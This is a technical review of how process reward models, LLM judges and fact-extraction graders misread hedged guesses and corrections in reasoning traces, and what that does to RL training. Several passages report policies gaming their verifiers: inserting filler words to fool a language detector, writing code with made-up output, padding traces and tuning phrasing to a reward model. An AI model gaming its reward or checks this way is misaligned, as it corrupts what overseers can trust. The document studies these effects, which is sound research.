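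To turn a PRM's scores into verdicts, He and colleagues flagged a section if its score was more than one standard deviation below the PRM's average over the dataset. They doubted that a cut-off tuned on ProcessBench would suit long traces. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did best among the PRMs, with an F1 of 29.2. On average, it flagged about 30% of a trace's faulty sections, and about 35% of the sections it flagged were faulty. A version ten times larger scored 26.4, and Skywork's 7B model scored 2.2.

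*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu et al., 2026) lists an F1 score of 73.5 for the same Qwen PRM on the short solutions of ProcessBench, but the two scores are only loosely comparable.

Part of the difficulty comes from using a fixed score cut-off. When He and colleagues ranked each trace's sections by the Qwen PRM's score, the lowest-ranked section was faulty 49% of the time. The five lowest contained 83% of the faulty sections that could have fit among them. The scores therefore help locate errors, even when applying a fixed cut-off to them works poorly. But five sections are nearly a third of an average trace, so a person would still have a lot to check.

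The best LLM judge, GPT-4-turbo-128k, found more of the faulty sections (57%), but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. The judges' scores were also clearly lower on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of up to 3,000, while the PRMs' lower scores held steady. He et al. suggest that this is because a PRM scores the sections in sequence, while a judge has to process the whole trace at once.

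DeltaBench has no separate result for sections that correct an earlier error, and all the graders in it are now old.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so many developers produce step labels automatically with the Monte Carlo method. They cut a solution off after a given step and have a *completion model* write K continuations from there. A program then checks the final answers and computes one of two labels:

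soft label = (continuations with the right answer) / K

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation has the right answer, otherwise 0

Both labels measure whether the completion model can still reach the right answer from that point. A wrong step is therefore falsely accepted whenever a continuation repairs it. The first-error rule produces false rejections in such cases.

Hard labels mark a step "right" if any of its K sampled continuations reaches the correct answer, so a wrong step will often pass even when each continuation has only a small chance of repairing it. Suppose that chance is 10%. With K = 8, the wrong step is labeled "right" with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If the chance of repair is 20%, this rises to 83%. More sampling makes the error more likely, and 16 continuations at 10% give 81%. Hard labels can also mark a correct step "wrong". If the problem is so hard that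 only 5% of continuations from a correct step succeed, all eight fail, and the step is mislabeled, about 66% of the time.

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K, using seven models from the Qwen2.5 family. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 67% and did not rise with model size. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. A filter that ignores continuations in which the model corrects the step raised accuracy for every model, but to no more than 71%.

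The labels also depend on which model generates the continuations. When Yang and colleagues used two completion models to label the same 1,000 solutions, the labels matched on only 79% of the steps, and they matched less often in longer solutions. Matching labels can also be wrong, because if both models correct a wrong step in their continuations, both will label it as right. The method also takes a lot of computing. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to label nearly a million steps with eight continuations each.

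If the completion model never recovers from a mistake, every continuation from a wrong step fails, and the labels nearly match those the first-error rule would give. If it recovers easily, wrong steps can be labeled correct. Replacing the completion model with a better one therefore changes what the labels mean, even though the procedure stays the same.

### What becomes of errors

How much an error should count against a solution depends on whether the answer relies on it. Lee and colleagues checked whether each step that an LLM judge had marked wrong in reasoning models' traces fed into a final answer. They could do this because their dataset records which earlier steps each step draws on.

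Only 14.4% of the errors led to a wrong answer. The models left 79.6% unused, often because they had abandoned that line of work before it produced an answer. The other 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still right.

The models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and a finished answer about six times. When a check of a recent step led to an explicit correction, 84% of the new statements were correct, compared with 64% of the statements they replaced. The new statements fed into a correct final answer 20% of the time, and the old ones 5%. A verifier that gives these corrections low scores penalizes some of the more reliable steps in the trace.

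The measured share of unused errors is probably too high, because the automatic labels miss some links between steps, which can make an error look unused when the answer relied on it. The judge also marked some sound steps as errors. The percentages count errors, not traces, so a trace with ten harmless slips and one mistake that makes the answer wrong adds ten to the harmless group. They therefore don't give the chance that a trace with an error reaches the right answer. But even if the true share of errors carried into a wrong answer were twice as high, about seven in ten errors would still do the answer no harm.

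## How a hedged guess is scored as a false statement

Step-by-step verifiers mostly work on mathematics, where a reader can check each step against earlier ones. Factual questions involve no calculation, so a grader has to compare the trace with a source such as Wikipedia. It first rewrites the trace as a list of short statements, which can turn a guess into a claim. Other graders don't make a list, but they mark text down for sounding unsure.

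### From sentences to a score

In the usual procedure, a program first splits the trace into sentences. A language model, the extractor, then rewrites each sentence as one or more *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one checkable claim and can be understood alone. A verifier compares each fact with the source, and the reward is the share of facts that the source supports.

The rewriting is necessary because sentences in a trace depend on the sentences around them for their meaning. A verifier that receives only "It moved there later" cannot check whether the claim is true.

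Take the question of where Australia's parliament sat in 1920, and this trace: "Possibly Canberra. But parliament moved there only in 1927. So it was Melbourne." An extractor that ignores the status of each statement produces this list:

| Sentence | Atomic fact | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "Possibly Canberra." | Australia's parliament sat in Canberra in 1920. | No |
| "But parliament moved there only in 1927." | Australia's parliament moved to Canberra in 1927. | Yes |
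| "So it was Melbourne." | Australia's parliament sat in Melbourne in 1920. | Yes |

The score is 2/3. A trace that states only the last two facts scores 1, although it reaches the same answer for the same reason. The first sentence of the original trace was a two-word fragment. The extractor added a subject, a verb and a date and dropped "possibly", which turned the fragment into a definite claim that the model never made.

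"Maybe" and "possibly" disappear during rewriting, but a retraction can disappear earlier, when the program splits the text. If the model writes "It was Canberra. No, that's wrong", the second sentence contains no fact about parliament, so the extractor returns nothing for it and the withdrawn statement stays on the list.

Suppositions are even harder to handle, because the word "suppose" appears once but applies to every sentence that follows from it. A model might write: "Suppose it was Canberra. Then members met in what is now Old Parliament House. But that building opened only in 1927." An extractor that reads one sentence at a time will treat the second as a plain statement and list a false claim about where members met, even if it recognises the supposition in the first.

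The verifier can't fix this, because it receives only the claim "Australia's parliament sat in Canberra in 1920", without the hedge. That claim is false, so the verifier is right to reject it. The extractor has to either leave the guess out or pass on the hedge, which a grader could then score as a probability.

If k of the M extracted facts are false guesses and the rest are true, the score is 1 − k/M. One false guess among three facts lowers the score by 0.33, and one among thirty lowers it by 0.03, so short traces lose the most from each false guess. If the model mentions a wrong candidate several times before dropping it, each mention counts unless the extractor merges duplicates.

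The same procedure gives lucky guesses too much credit. It counts a correct "Possibly Melbourne" as a true fact and scores it as highly as a statement the model had good grounds for.

### What three training methods extract

Three recent methods use a factuality score of this kind as part of a training reward. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to break the trace into atomic facts and check each against relevant Wikipedia passages. The procedure is adapted from FActScore, a 2023 method for scoring finished text such as biographies. Such text contains few guesses and hardly any retractions.

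The KnowRL paper prints the prompt that filtered its training questions but not the one that extracts facts, and it mentions no rule for hedged, hypothetical or withdrawn statements. GPT-4o-mini may leave some of them out without being told to. How these statements are handled matters particularly for KnowRL because Ren and colleagues observed that, on simple factual questions, the model typically proposes an answer first and then checks it, so a trace normally opens with a guess.

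*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) describes a method called FSPO, which splits the reasoning trace into sentences and scores them without rewriting them. A verifier called HHEM-2.1 compares each whole sentence with the evidence supplied for the question. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither. A hedge such as "possibly" is therefore still in the sentence when the verifier scores it.

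Li and Ng note that exploratory sentences can count as neutral, but their examples are "Aha" and "Wait", which have no content to check. The paper doesn't discuss suppositions, withdrawn statements, or guesses with content, such as "Possibly Canberra". Each sentence also keeps its own score, even if a later one retracts it. Without the rewriting, a verifier could reasonably call "So it was Melbourne" neutral even though it is the right answer, because the sentence doesn't specify what was in Melbourne.

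*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most explicit of the three papers and prints its extraction prompt in full. GPT-4o receives one sentence and returns its atomic facts, each with the exact words it came from. The prompt includes an instruction to "remove subjective opinions, speculation, reasoning steps, and discourse connectors", which is the closest any of the three papers comes to exempting guesses.

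The rule can be read in two ways, though. Removing a connector such as "therefore" means deleting the word and keeping the rest of the sentence. If the extractor removes speculation the same way, it deletes "possibly" and keeps Canberra, which is the misreading in the table. The rule could also mean that the extractor should discard the whole guess. None of the prompt's five worked examples contains a hedge or a supposition, so they don't show which reading GPT-4o follows.

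The prompt contains no rule for withdrawn statements. GPT-4o couldn't reliably apply one anyway, because the template has a slot for only one sentence, so the model would not receive the later sentence that withdraws it. Nor would it receive the supposition behind a conclusion if that supposition came two sentences earlier. The paper also says the extraction step replaces pronouns with what they refer to, but the printed template gives no context for identifying those references.

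### How a guess enters the reward

KnowRL's factual reward is the simple share:

r_fact = (v_1 + … + v_M) / M

Here v_j is 1 if the source supports fact j and 0 if it doesn't, and this reward is 0 if the trace contains no facts. The total reward also includes +1 or −1 for the output format, and +2 for a right answer, +1 for an explicit refusal to answer, or −1 for a wrong answer. If its format is correct, the Canberra trace as extracted above would receive a total reward of 1 + 2 + 0.67 = 3.67, and the version without the guess would receive 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

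FSPO adds the average sentence score to a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer:

R = R_answer + (s_1 + … + s_N) / N

The average runs over all N sentences, including neutral ones.

In FARCA, the verifier gives each fact a support score h between 0 and 1, and the program converts h to r = 2h − 1. A supported fact scores close to 1 and a contradicted one close to −1. The factual reward is the average of w × r over the extracted facts, where w is a reliability weight. The total reward is this average plus 1 or minus 1 for the format, and plus 1 or minus 1 for the answer.

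The table below shows the factual part of each reward for the Canberra trace, assuming that the verifier fully supports the other two sentences and that FARCA's weights are all 1. Without the guess, every method would give 1.

| What happens to "Possibly Canberra" | KnowRL | FSPO | FARCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier finds it contradicted | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The verifier finds it neutral | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
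| The extractor leaves it out | 1 | not available | 1 |

In FSPO, treating the guess as neutral lowers this trace's score as much as KnowRL's misreading would, because the sentence adds nothing to the sum but still adds one to N. Only leaving the guess out of the count would avoid the penalty, and FSPO has no stage that could do this. A bare "Wait" dilutes the score in the same way.

FARCA's reliability weight doesn't help here either. Xie and colleagues designed it for a different fault, a verifier that reaches its verdict without using the evidence. They run the verifier a second time without the evidence sentence most similar to the fact, measure how far r moves (Δ), and set

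w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ − 0.16) / 0.2))

so a verdict that barely changes gets a low weight. For the Canberra fact, the relevant evidence is the sentence about the move in 1927. If removing it takes the verdict from contradicted (−1) to neutral (0), Δ is 1 and w is about 0.99. The verdict gets almost full weight because it does rest on the evidence. The mistake was made earlier, when the extractor turned a guess into a claim.

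FSPO and FARCA also use their verdicts to adjust the advantage of individual sentences or phrases, so misreading a guess as a false claim can change the advantage assigned to the guess itself.

### Results of the three methods

KnowRL's best-known result concerns SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. On a sample of 300 questions, training reduced the share of wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 78.00% to 57.67%, while refusals rose from 20.33% to 40.67%. The model therefore answered five questions correctly both before and after training, and replaced some of its wrong answers with refusals.

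The factual score contributed little to that change. Training with only the format and answer rewards, including the +1 for refusing, reduced wrong answers to 60.67%. Training with only the format reward and the factual score produced 80.67% wrong answers, compared with 74.00% for the format reward alone. On the Chinese version of the benchmark, adding the factual score to the format and answer rewards raised wrong answers from 41.00% to 58.33%.

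However, the same factual reward without the answer reward gave the best result on the GPQA science questions (47.47%, against 39.39% with the format reward alone) and tied for the best on AIME 2025. Those scores would probably have fallen if the reward had badly damaged the model's ability to explore. But they come from single runs on small tests, so they are weak evidence at most that it didn't.

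During KnowRL training, the share of supported facts rose and the outputs became much shorter. Ren and colleagues interpret this as the model learning the limits of its knowledge and no longer making things up. The same changes would appear if the model had stopped writing down its guesses.

By contrast, FSPO's outputs were about as long as those of a model trained with ordinary GRPO, and its factual scores were higher. FSPO training raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, from 38.2% to 58.4%. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 65.2% to 89.5%, but most of the training data was mathematics, so much of that gain must come from ordinary training on such problems.

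Xie and colleagues later compared all three methods on smaller models. With Qwen2.5-3B, FARCA scored 45.41% on TruthfulQA, KnowRL 41.98% and FSPO 35.49%. GRPO with only format and answer rewards scored 42.59%, ahead of both older factual methods. They attribute this to KnowRL and FSPO giving one score to text that mixes true and false facts. Misread guesses could also have lowered the older methods' scores, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. Xie and colleagues also tested FARCA without several of its parts, but they didn't test it without the rule about speculation.

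None of the three papers reports how many of its false facts began as guesses. A small audit of the extracted lists would show this and take little work compared with the training runs.

### Claims chosen after the solution is finished

An extractor can take a few claims from a trace instead of going through it sentence by sentence. In *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model that solved the problem appends a fixed number of claims, usually five, "selected from your completed solution". Each should be an intermediate statement that the model used to reach its answer, preferably one that, if wrong, would undermine that answer. The same model then receives the problem and the claims, without the trace, and tries to refute each claim.

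If a share s of a solution's M claims survives, the solution gets the weight s^M. With five claims, one refutation lowers the weight from 1 to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Xu and colleagues use these weights in a vote among sampled solutions and don't train on them. In one comparison with the same number of model calls, Gemma-4-12B scored 88.75% on a 2025 competition with the weighted vote and 76.67% with a plain majority vote.

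The prompts don't mention hedged, supposed or withdrawn statements, but the selection rule should still exclude most abandoned guesses. The model didn't use "Parliament sat in Canberra in 1920" to reach "Melbourne", and it has already rejected Canberra by the time it selects its claims.

Proofs by contradiction remain a problem because their opening supposition is an intermediate statement that the conclusion depends on. If the model lists "m² = 4n + 3" as a claim and omits the word "suppose", it counts as an assertion under the checking prompt, and the checker will correctly refute it. The prompt calls for clear and precise claims but not for the assumptions they depend on.

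Before any checking, the longer prompt that asks for claims also lowered the accuracy of single solutions from GPT-OSS-20B by 0.65 to 4.56 percentage points on the four benchmarks.

### Graders that mark down uncertain wording

A grader can penalise a guess without extracting a claim from it, because uncertain wording itself lowers the score. Unlike the misreading above, this also affects correct guesses. If the correct answer is Melbourne, a fact-checking reward that drops the hedge marks down "Possibly Canberra" but gives "Possibly Melbourne" full marks, while a grader that penalises uncertain wording marks down both.

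Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) made the clearest early measurement in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They tested an openly available OpenAssistant reward model trained on human preferences between responses. The questions had the form "What is the capital of X?", and the responses were phrases such as "I think it's". Across 183 question–answer pairs and 30 common phrasings, the mean reward was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for phrasings that expressed certainty, and −1.86 for hedged ones.

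The reward model had presumably learned this from its training data. In the preference datasets used to train it, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. In direct comparisons, people chose a hedged text 9% less often than a plain one. These differences are small, unlike the very large one in the reward model's scores. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so people weren't rewarding confidence as such.

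LLM judges show a similar tendency even when they only have to decide whether an answer is right. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced the EMBER benchmark to measure this. Its question-answering half has 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, each with a human verdict on its correctness. GPT-4o wrote a hedged and a confident version of each answer, using the 20 most frequent phrases of each kind from Zhou and colleagues' work, and people checked the results. The judge received the question, a reference answer and one version. The right verdict was the same for every version of an answer.

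| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

These figures are for the 844 correct answers from GPT-4. A hedge made the smaller judge reject about half of the answers it would otherwise have accepted. It also raised that judge's accuracy on wrong answers from 46.8% to 87.2%, as one would expect if a hedge pushes every verdict towards "incorrect". The larger judge's accuracy on the correct answers fell by only three points.

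EMBER's other half has 823 pairs of responses to instructions, and the judge has to pick the one correct response in each pair. Across both halves, all five judges, including GPT-4o, changed some verdicts because of the added phrases, though the effect was generally smaller for larger models. Human judges based their verdicts on correctness and showed no such bias.

This is compatible with the preference data, because EMBER's human judges had to decide what was correct, while the preference annotators chose the response they liked better. A reader may reasonably like a hedged answer less.

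Some of the judges' rejections may be more reasonable than they seem. One hedge in the benchmark is "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict judge could read as a refusal. Such phrases probably don't account for all of the smaller Llama's errors.

### From short answers to long traces

Both studies are old, and EMBER's figures for models from 2024 or earlier are a poor guide to judges from 2025 and 2026, especially since the larger Llama was already much steadier. But newer training methods still use models of that generation. KnowRL uses GPT-4o-mini, and FARCA uses GPT-4o both to extract facts and to grade benchmark answers. The same penalty can also be deliberate, as in the *Beyond Correctness* judge prompt, which counts random guessing as a flaw.

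Both studies also tested short answers, where a hedge usually applies to the one statement the user asked for. A reasoning trace of several thousand tokens may contain dozens of hedges, most of them on intermediate steps that the model later settles. A judge might stop reacting to hedges after the first few, or each one might lower the score a little further. Neither study can show which happens.

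A grader can also give a hedged answer a lower score because the hedge suggests that the answer may be wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of nine models, 53% of the answers with expressions of certainty were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones, so a grader that doesn't know the right answer has some reason to do this. The evidence is weaker for reasoning traces. In Lee and colleagues' data, the steps that models doubted were correct only somewhat less often than those they affirmed, which would justify lowering the score modestly for doubt. But once the model has checked a guess and replaced it, the earlier doubt is no longer a reason to distrust the result.

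EMBER's judges had a reference answer and could have ignored the wording, yet the smaller Llama rejected half of the correct hedged answers. A judge that scores the intermediate steps of a trace usually has no reference for them, so it may rely more on how confident the text sounds.

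## What misread steps do to training

A verifier that misreads guesses and corrections makes the reward less accurate, and the effect on training depends on where the verifier errs. If it errs equally often on every kind of trace, the policy usually still learns to solve problems, but more slowly. Training can teach the wrong lesson when the errors fall mostly on traces that show a particular habit, because the policy can then raise its score by dropping the habit.

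### Errors that fall evenly

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, work out what happens in the even case. Let the true reward R* be 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. The verifier accepts a wrong solution with probability a (a false acceptance) and rejects a right one with probability b (a false rejection). The expected reward is then

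E[R | R*] = a + (1 − a − b) × R*

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, a wrong solution earns 0.1 on average and a right one earns 0.7. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, but right solutions still earn more on average, as they do whenever a + b is less than 1.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant a and leaves only the factor 1 − a − b. This factor, known as Youden's index or J, is the share of right solutions the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a simplified model of GRPO to derive that the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative.

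Experiments mostly agree with the theory. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, so J was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

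The formula assumes that a and b are the same for every solution. Cai and colleagues point out that real verifiers break this assumption, for instance when a stock phrase makes a false acceptance more likely.

### Errors that follow a habit

Suppose a verifier rejects 5% of correct solutions in plain wording but 40% of correct solutions that contain a hedge or a correction. The plain solutions then get an average reward of 0.95 and the others 0.60. The true reward is the same for both, so the expected reward is no longer a rescaled version of it, and training selects against hedges and corrections.

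A graded score has the same effect. Take a question to which the policy writes four traces, all with the right answer. The reward is 1 for the answer plus the share of steps that a process verifier accepts. Two traces go straight to the answer and score 2.0. The other two contain guesses and corrections, and the verifier rejects four of their ten steps, so they score 1.6. The average is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2:

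| Trace | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| With guesses and corrections | 1.6 | −1 |
| With guesses and corrections | 1.6 | −1 |
| Plain | 2.0 | +1 |
| Plain | 2.0 | +1 |

If the reward depended only on the answer, every advantage would be zero. Because of the misreading, training on this question discourages guesses and corrections, and basic GRPO also applies the −1 advantage to the sound steps in the two traces.

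The size of the penalty makes no difference here. If the verifier took off only 0.02, the rewards would be 1.98 and 2.0, the standard deviation would be 0.01, and the advantages would again be −1 and +1. Giving the process verifier's score a tiny weight therefore doesn't reduce the effect of its mistakes in a group where every answer is right. Cai and colleagues ran into the same property when they tried to correct noisy rewards. GRPO's normalisation cancels any correction that only shifts or rescales the rewards, so they apply theirs afterwards.

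When the verifier consistently penalizes hedged traces, the updates add up over many questions. Random errors can produce equally large advantages in a single group, but their updates would largely cancel. If the verifier took 0.4 off two traces picked at random, hedged traces would be no more likely to be penalized than plain ones.

Wrong answers in the group weaken the effect. Adding four wrong traces that score 0.8 each changes the advantages to about +0.58 for the hedged traces, +1.35 for the plain ones and −0.96 for the wrong ones. Training then makes the hedged traces more likely, but by less than the plain ones. The distortion is therefore greatest on questions that the policy reliably answers correctly, and these become more common as training succeeds.

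Gupta and Joshi describe two variants of GRPO that behave differently. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the four-trace example are −0.2 and +0.2, or only −0.01 and +0.01 with the smaller penalty. DAPO discards any group whose outputs all have the same reward. It would discard this group under an answer-only reward, but would keep it if step scores gave the traces different rewards.

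### When correcting a mistake pays

The four traces all had right answers. A different comparison applies when a trace already contains a mistake and the policy can either correct it or carry on to a wrong answer. Let c be the probability that the verifier accepts a solution that corrects its mistake, and w the probability that it accepts a wrong solution that doesn't. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection 0, correcting earns c on average and carrying on earns w. Correcting a mistake pays only if

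c > w

that is, if the verifier accepts corrected solutions more often than uncorrected wrong ones.

Some attempts at correction fail. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, and the verifier accepts failed attempts as often as other wrong solutions, attempting earns qc + (1 − q)w. This beats w by q(c − w), so a low success rate makes the benefit smaller but leaves the threshold where it was. The threshold does move if the verifier is harsher on failed attempts, perhaps because it reacts to the word "wait". Let it accept them with probability f. The condition becomes

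qc + (1 − q)f > w

With c = 0.6, w = 0.3, f = 0.1 and q = 0.3, the left side is 0.25, so attempting a correction reduces reward even though the verifier accepts successful corrections twice as often as uncorrected mistakes.

A verifier can look good overall and still reward a policy more for leaving a mistake than for correcting it. In a test by Yang and colleagues, Math-Shepherd's PRM accepted 79% of error-free solutions and 27% of self-corrected ones. Suppose one right solution in ten is self-corrected and the PRM also accepts 30% of wrong solutions. It then accepts about 74% of right solutions overall, J is 0.44, and the theory predicts steady learning. Yet a policy that has made a mistake earns, on average, 0.27 if it corrects the mistake and 0.30 if it doesn't. The 30% is invented for the example. The test contained no wrong solutions, so its results don't show whether any of the three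 PRMs accepts self-corrected solutions more often than wrong ones.

A separate reward for the answer preserves an incentive to correct mistakes. In the four-trace example, a right answer adds a full point, while the step share can fall by at most one point. Attempting a correction then raises the expected reward if its chance of success is greater than the drop in step share. If the attempt would lower the share by 0.3, it has to succeed more than 30% of the time. A policy trained this way would still learn to fix mistakes it has a good chance of fixing, but it would have less incentive to recheck steps that are only slightly likely to be wrong.

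Some pressure against corrected mistakes is justified, because avoiding a mistake is better than making it and fixing it. A reward for the whole trace reinforces both the mistake and the repair. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) warns that reinforcement learning could therefore make a model rely too heavily on reflection and write needlessly long traces. The paper's algorithm sets the advantage to zero for steps the model rejects but keeps it for the model's verdicts on steps. Training then neither encourages nor punishes the rejected step, but it can still reward the decision to reject it.

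### Habits that training would change

How the grader misreads the trace determines which habit training weakens. If the grader marks down uncertain wording, the easiest way for the policy to score higher is to drop "probably" and change nothing else. The reasoning would be no worse, but readers would lose a useful sign of which steps may be wrong.

If the extractor in a factuality reward deletes hedges, "possibly Canberra" and "it was Canberra" receive the same penalty when the answer is wrong. Rewording a guess therefore doesn't help the policy, which can only score higher by writing down fewer guesses. This would matter little on questions where the first idea is usually right, but it would reduce exploration on hard problems, where a model may have to try several candidates before one works.

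If a verifier follows the first-error rule, correcting a mistake doesn't recover any of the lost score. This reduces the incentive to look for mistakes, so models will probably check their work less often. They might also stop acknowledging their corrections. If the verifier detects an error mainly because a later sentence acknowledges it, a trace that switches to the right number without comment will score higher than one with an explicit correction.

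When a reward averages over steps or facts, the policy can also offset a penalty by adding true ones. A trace with one false fact among three scores 0.67, but adding six true facts, even trivial ones, raises the score to 0.89. The policy may therefore pad its traces instead of cutting the guesses, so a change in length alone does not show whether misreading has done any harm.

### Reinforcement learning runs

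A clean test would train two copies of one policy with graders that differ only in how they treat hedges and corrections, and count the guesses, checks and corrections in both. None of the runs below does this. Gupta and Joshi tabulate sixteen training studies by kind of grading error, and hedges or corrections trigger the error in none of them.

The closest controlled experiment studied grading errors triggered by something other than misread steps. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add several long decimal numbers. A program could compute the right answers, so the team knew every mistake its altered verifiers made. One verifier rejected right answers in any output that contained a common marker for a displayed formula. The models stopped using the marker, then learned the arithmetic, and ended close to the accuracy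 they reached with a perfect verifier.

A harsher verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Almost all correct answers failed at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models learned the task later than they would have with a perfect verifier.

These results are good evidence for half of the argument, that a policy unlearns whatever triggers false rejections. It may do so by changing only the surface of its text, as OLMo did. Whether it also gets worse at the task depends on whether it needed the habit. Accuracy recovered because arithmetic doesn't require formula markers or English, but a hard problem may require trial and error. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects everything from one domain, the policy can't improve there. Problems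 that a policy solves only by correcting itself could become such a domain.

False acceptances did more damage in the same experiments. When the verifier accepted any output containing "Certainly", accuracy rose and then stalled below its normal level. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the models began writing code followed by made-up output. For trigger words that were common from the start, the result depended on whether the outputs containing them were already better or worse than average. A grader that accepts wrong answers because they sound confident would probably act more like the "Certainly" verifier, since confident answers tend to be right more often than hedged ones.

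There is also evidence that policies adapt their wording to a PRM. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a policy trained with GRPO against a PRM lost 43% of its gain in reward when its responses were rephrased. Much of the gain therefore came from phrasing that suited the PRM, although the figure doesn't show whether the phrasing had become bolder. Policies adapt their layout too. When *ScalePRM* based 40% of the reward on the average step score and the rest on an overall verdict, the number of steps per solution rose throughout training, as expected from the padding argument.

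*KnowCoder-A1* (2025) comes closest to testing for lost exploration. It trains an agent to answer questions by querying a database of facts. In one experiment, the agent received a penalty of 0.2 for each query that timed out or named a type of entry or relation it had not yet come across, up to a total of 0.5. Applying these penalties in both stages of training led to scores about 2 to 5 points lower on three benchmarks than applying them only in the second stage. The paper suggests that early penalties may have discouraged attempts that could have led to correct answers. That is plausible, but the penalised queries had real faults and were not misread guesses, and the experiment measured accuracy, not exploration.

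Some developers already design rewards with this worry in mind. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) gives the right thoughts in a correct solution a small bonus and the wrong ones an equal penalty. Both are largest when all the sampled solutions are correct and shrink towards zero as fewer of them are, so trial and error is penalised only lightly on hard questions. If the grader mistook guesses for false claims, this design would concentrate the harm on easy questions, where a policy least needs to guess. The policy could still learn to avoid guessing on easy questions and carry that habit over to harder ones.

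The best evidence against serious harm comes from Zou and colleagues. They added scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was not trained on long traces, to the reward for two policies and compared this with rule-based GRPO on four benchmarks. Accuracy with the scores was higher in six of the eight comparisons, equal in one and 0.3 points lower in the other. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 accuracy was 92.8% with the scores and 89.6% without them.

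An imperfect PRM can evidently help, but this one was the most lenient towards self-corrected solutions in Yang and colleagues' test. The reward also included the final answer, which protects corrections. A stricter PRM might have done worse. Zou and colleagues report accuracy but did not count guesses or corrections, so how often the model guessed or corrected itself could have changed while accuracy improved.

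A shorter trace does not necessarily contain fewer useful checks. *R2-Write* (2026) trains models for open-ended writing and adds a reward for good reflection and revision. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this reward shortened the thinking by 20% and improved the reflections, which were judged on whether they found real problems and whether the final text applied the fixes. Some of the shortening that Ren and colleagues saw with their factuality reward could likewise have come from less repetition.

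### Training data picked by a PRM

Misreading steps can also affect training that doesn't use reinforcement learning. Developers often fine-tune a small model on traces from a larger one, and they can use a PRM to choose the traces. If the PRM gives corrections low scores, the small model will be trained on fewer of them.

Zou and colleagues tested several PRMs in this role. Each PRM scored the steps of 59,000 traces from a Gemini model, and the average of a trace's step scores became its overall score. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each PRM's top 1,000 traces, on 1,000 random ones and on 1,000 that people had selected. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

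| Traces chosen by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 71.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| The same 72B PRM, from final responses | 36.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
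| People | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |

Math-Shepherd's picks did worse than random ones on all four tests, and Skywork's did worse on both AIME sets. None of the PRMs beat the human selection when scoring the traces. But the 2024 AIME set has only 30 problems, and the team used only 15 from 2025. Math-Shepherd's picks trailed random ones by one problem on the 2024 set, two on the 2025 set, and three out of 500 on MATH-500.

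The three 7B PRMs rank in the same order here as in Yang and colleagues' test of self-corrected solutions, with Qwen's first and Math-Shepherd last. We would expect this order if misread corrections made the selection worse, but the PRMs also rank this way on error-free solutions, so Qwen's may simply be the best of the three.

To test whether the traces were the problem, Zou and colleagues had the 72B PRM score only the final responses, then used those scores to select full outputs for fine-tuning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 33.3% to 36.7%, which is one more problem out of 30. It stayed the same on AIME 2025 and rose by 0.8 and 1.5 points on the other two tests. These results favour scoring only the response, but the gains are too small to be conclusive.

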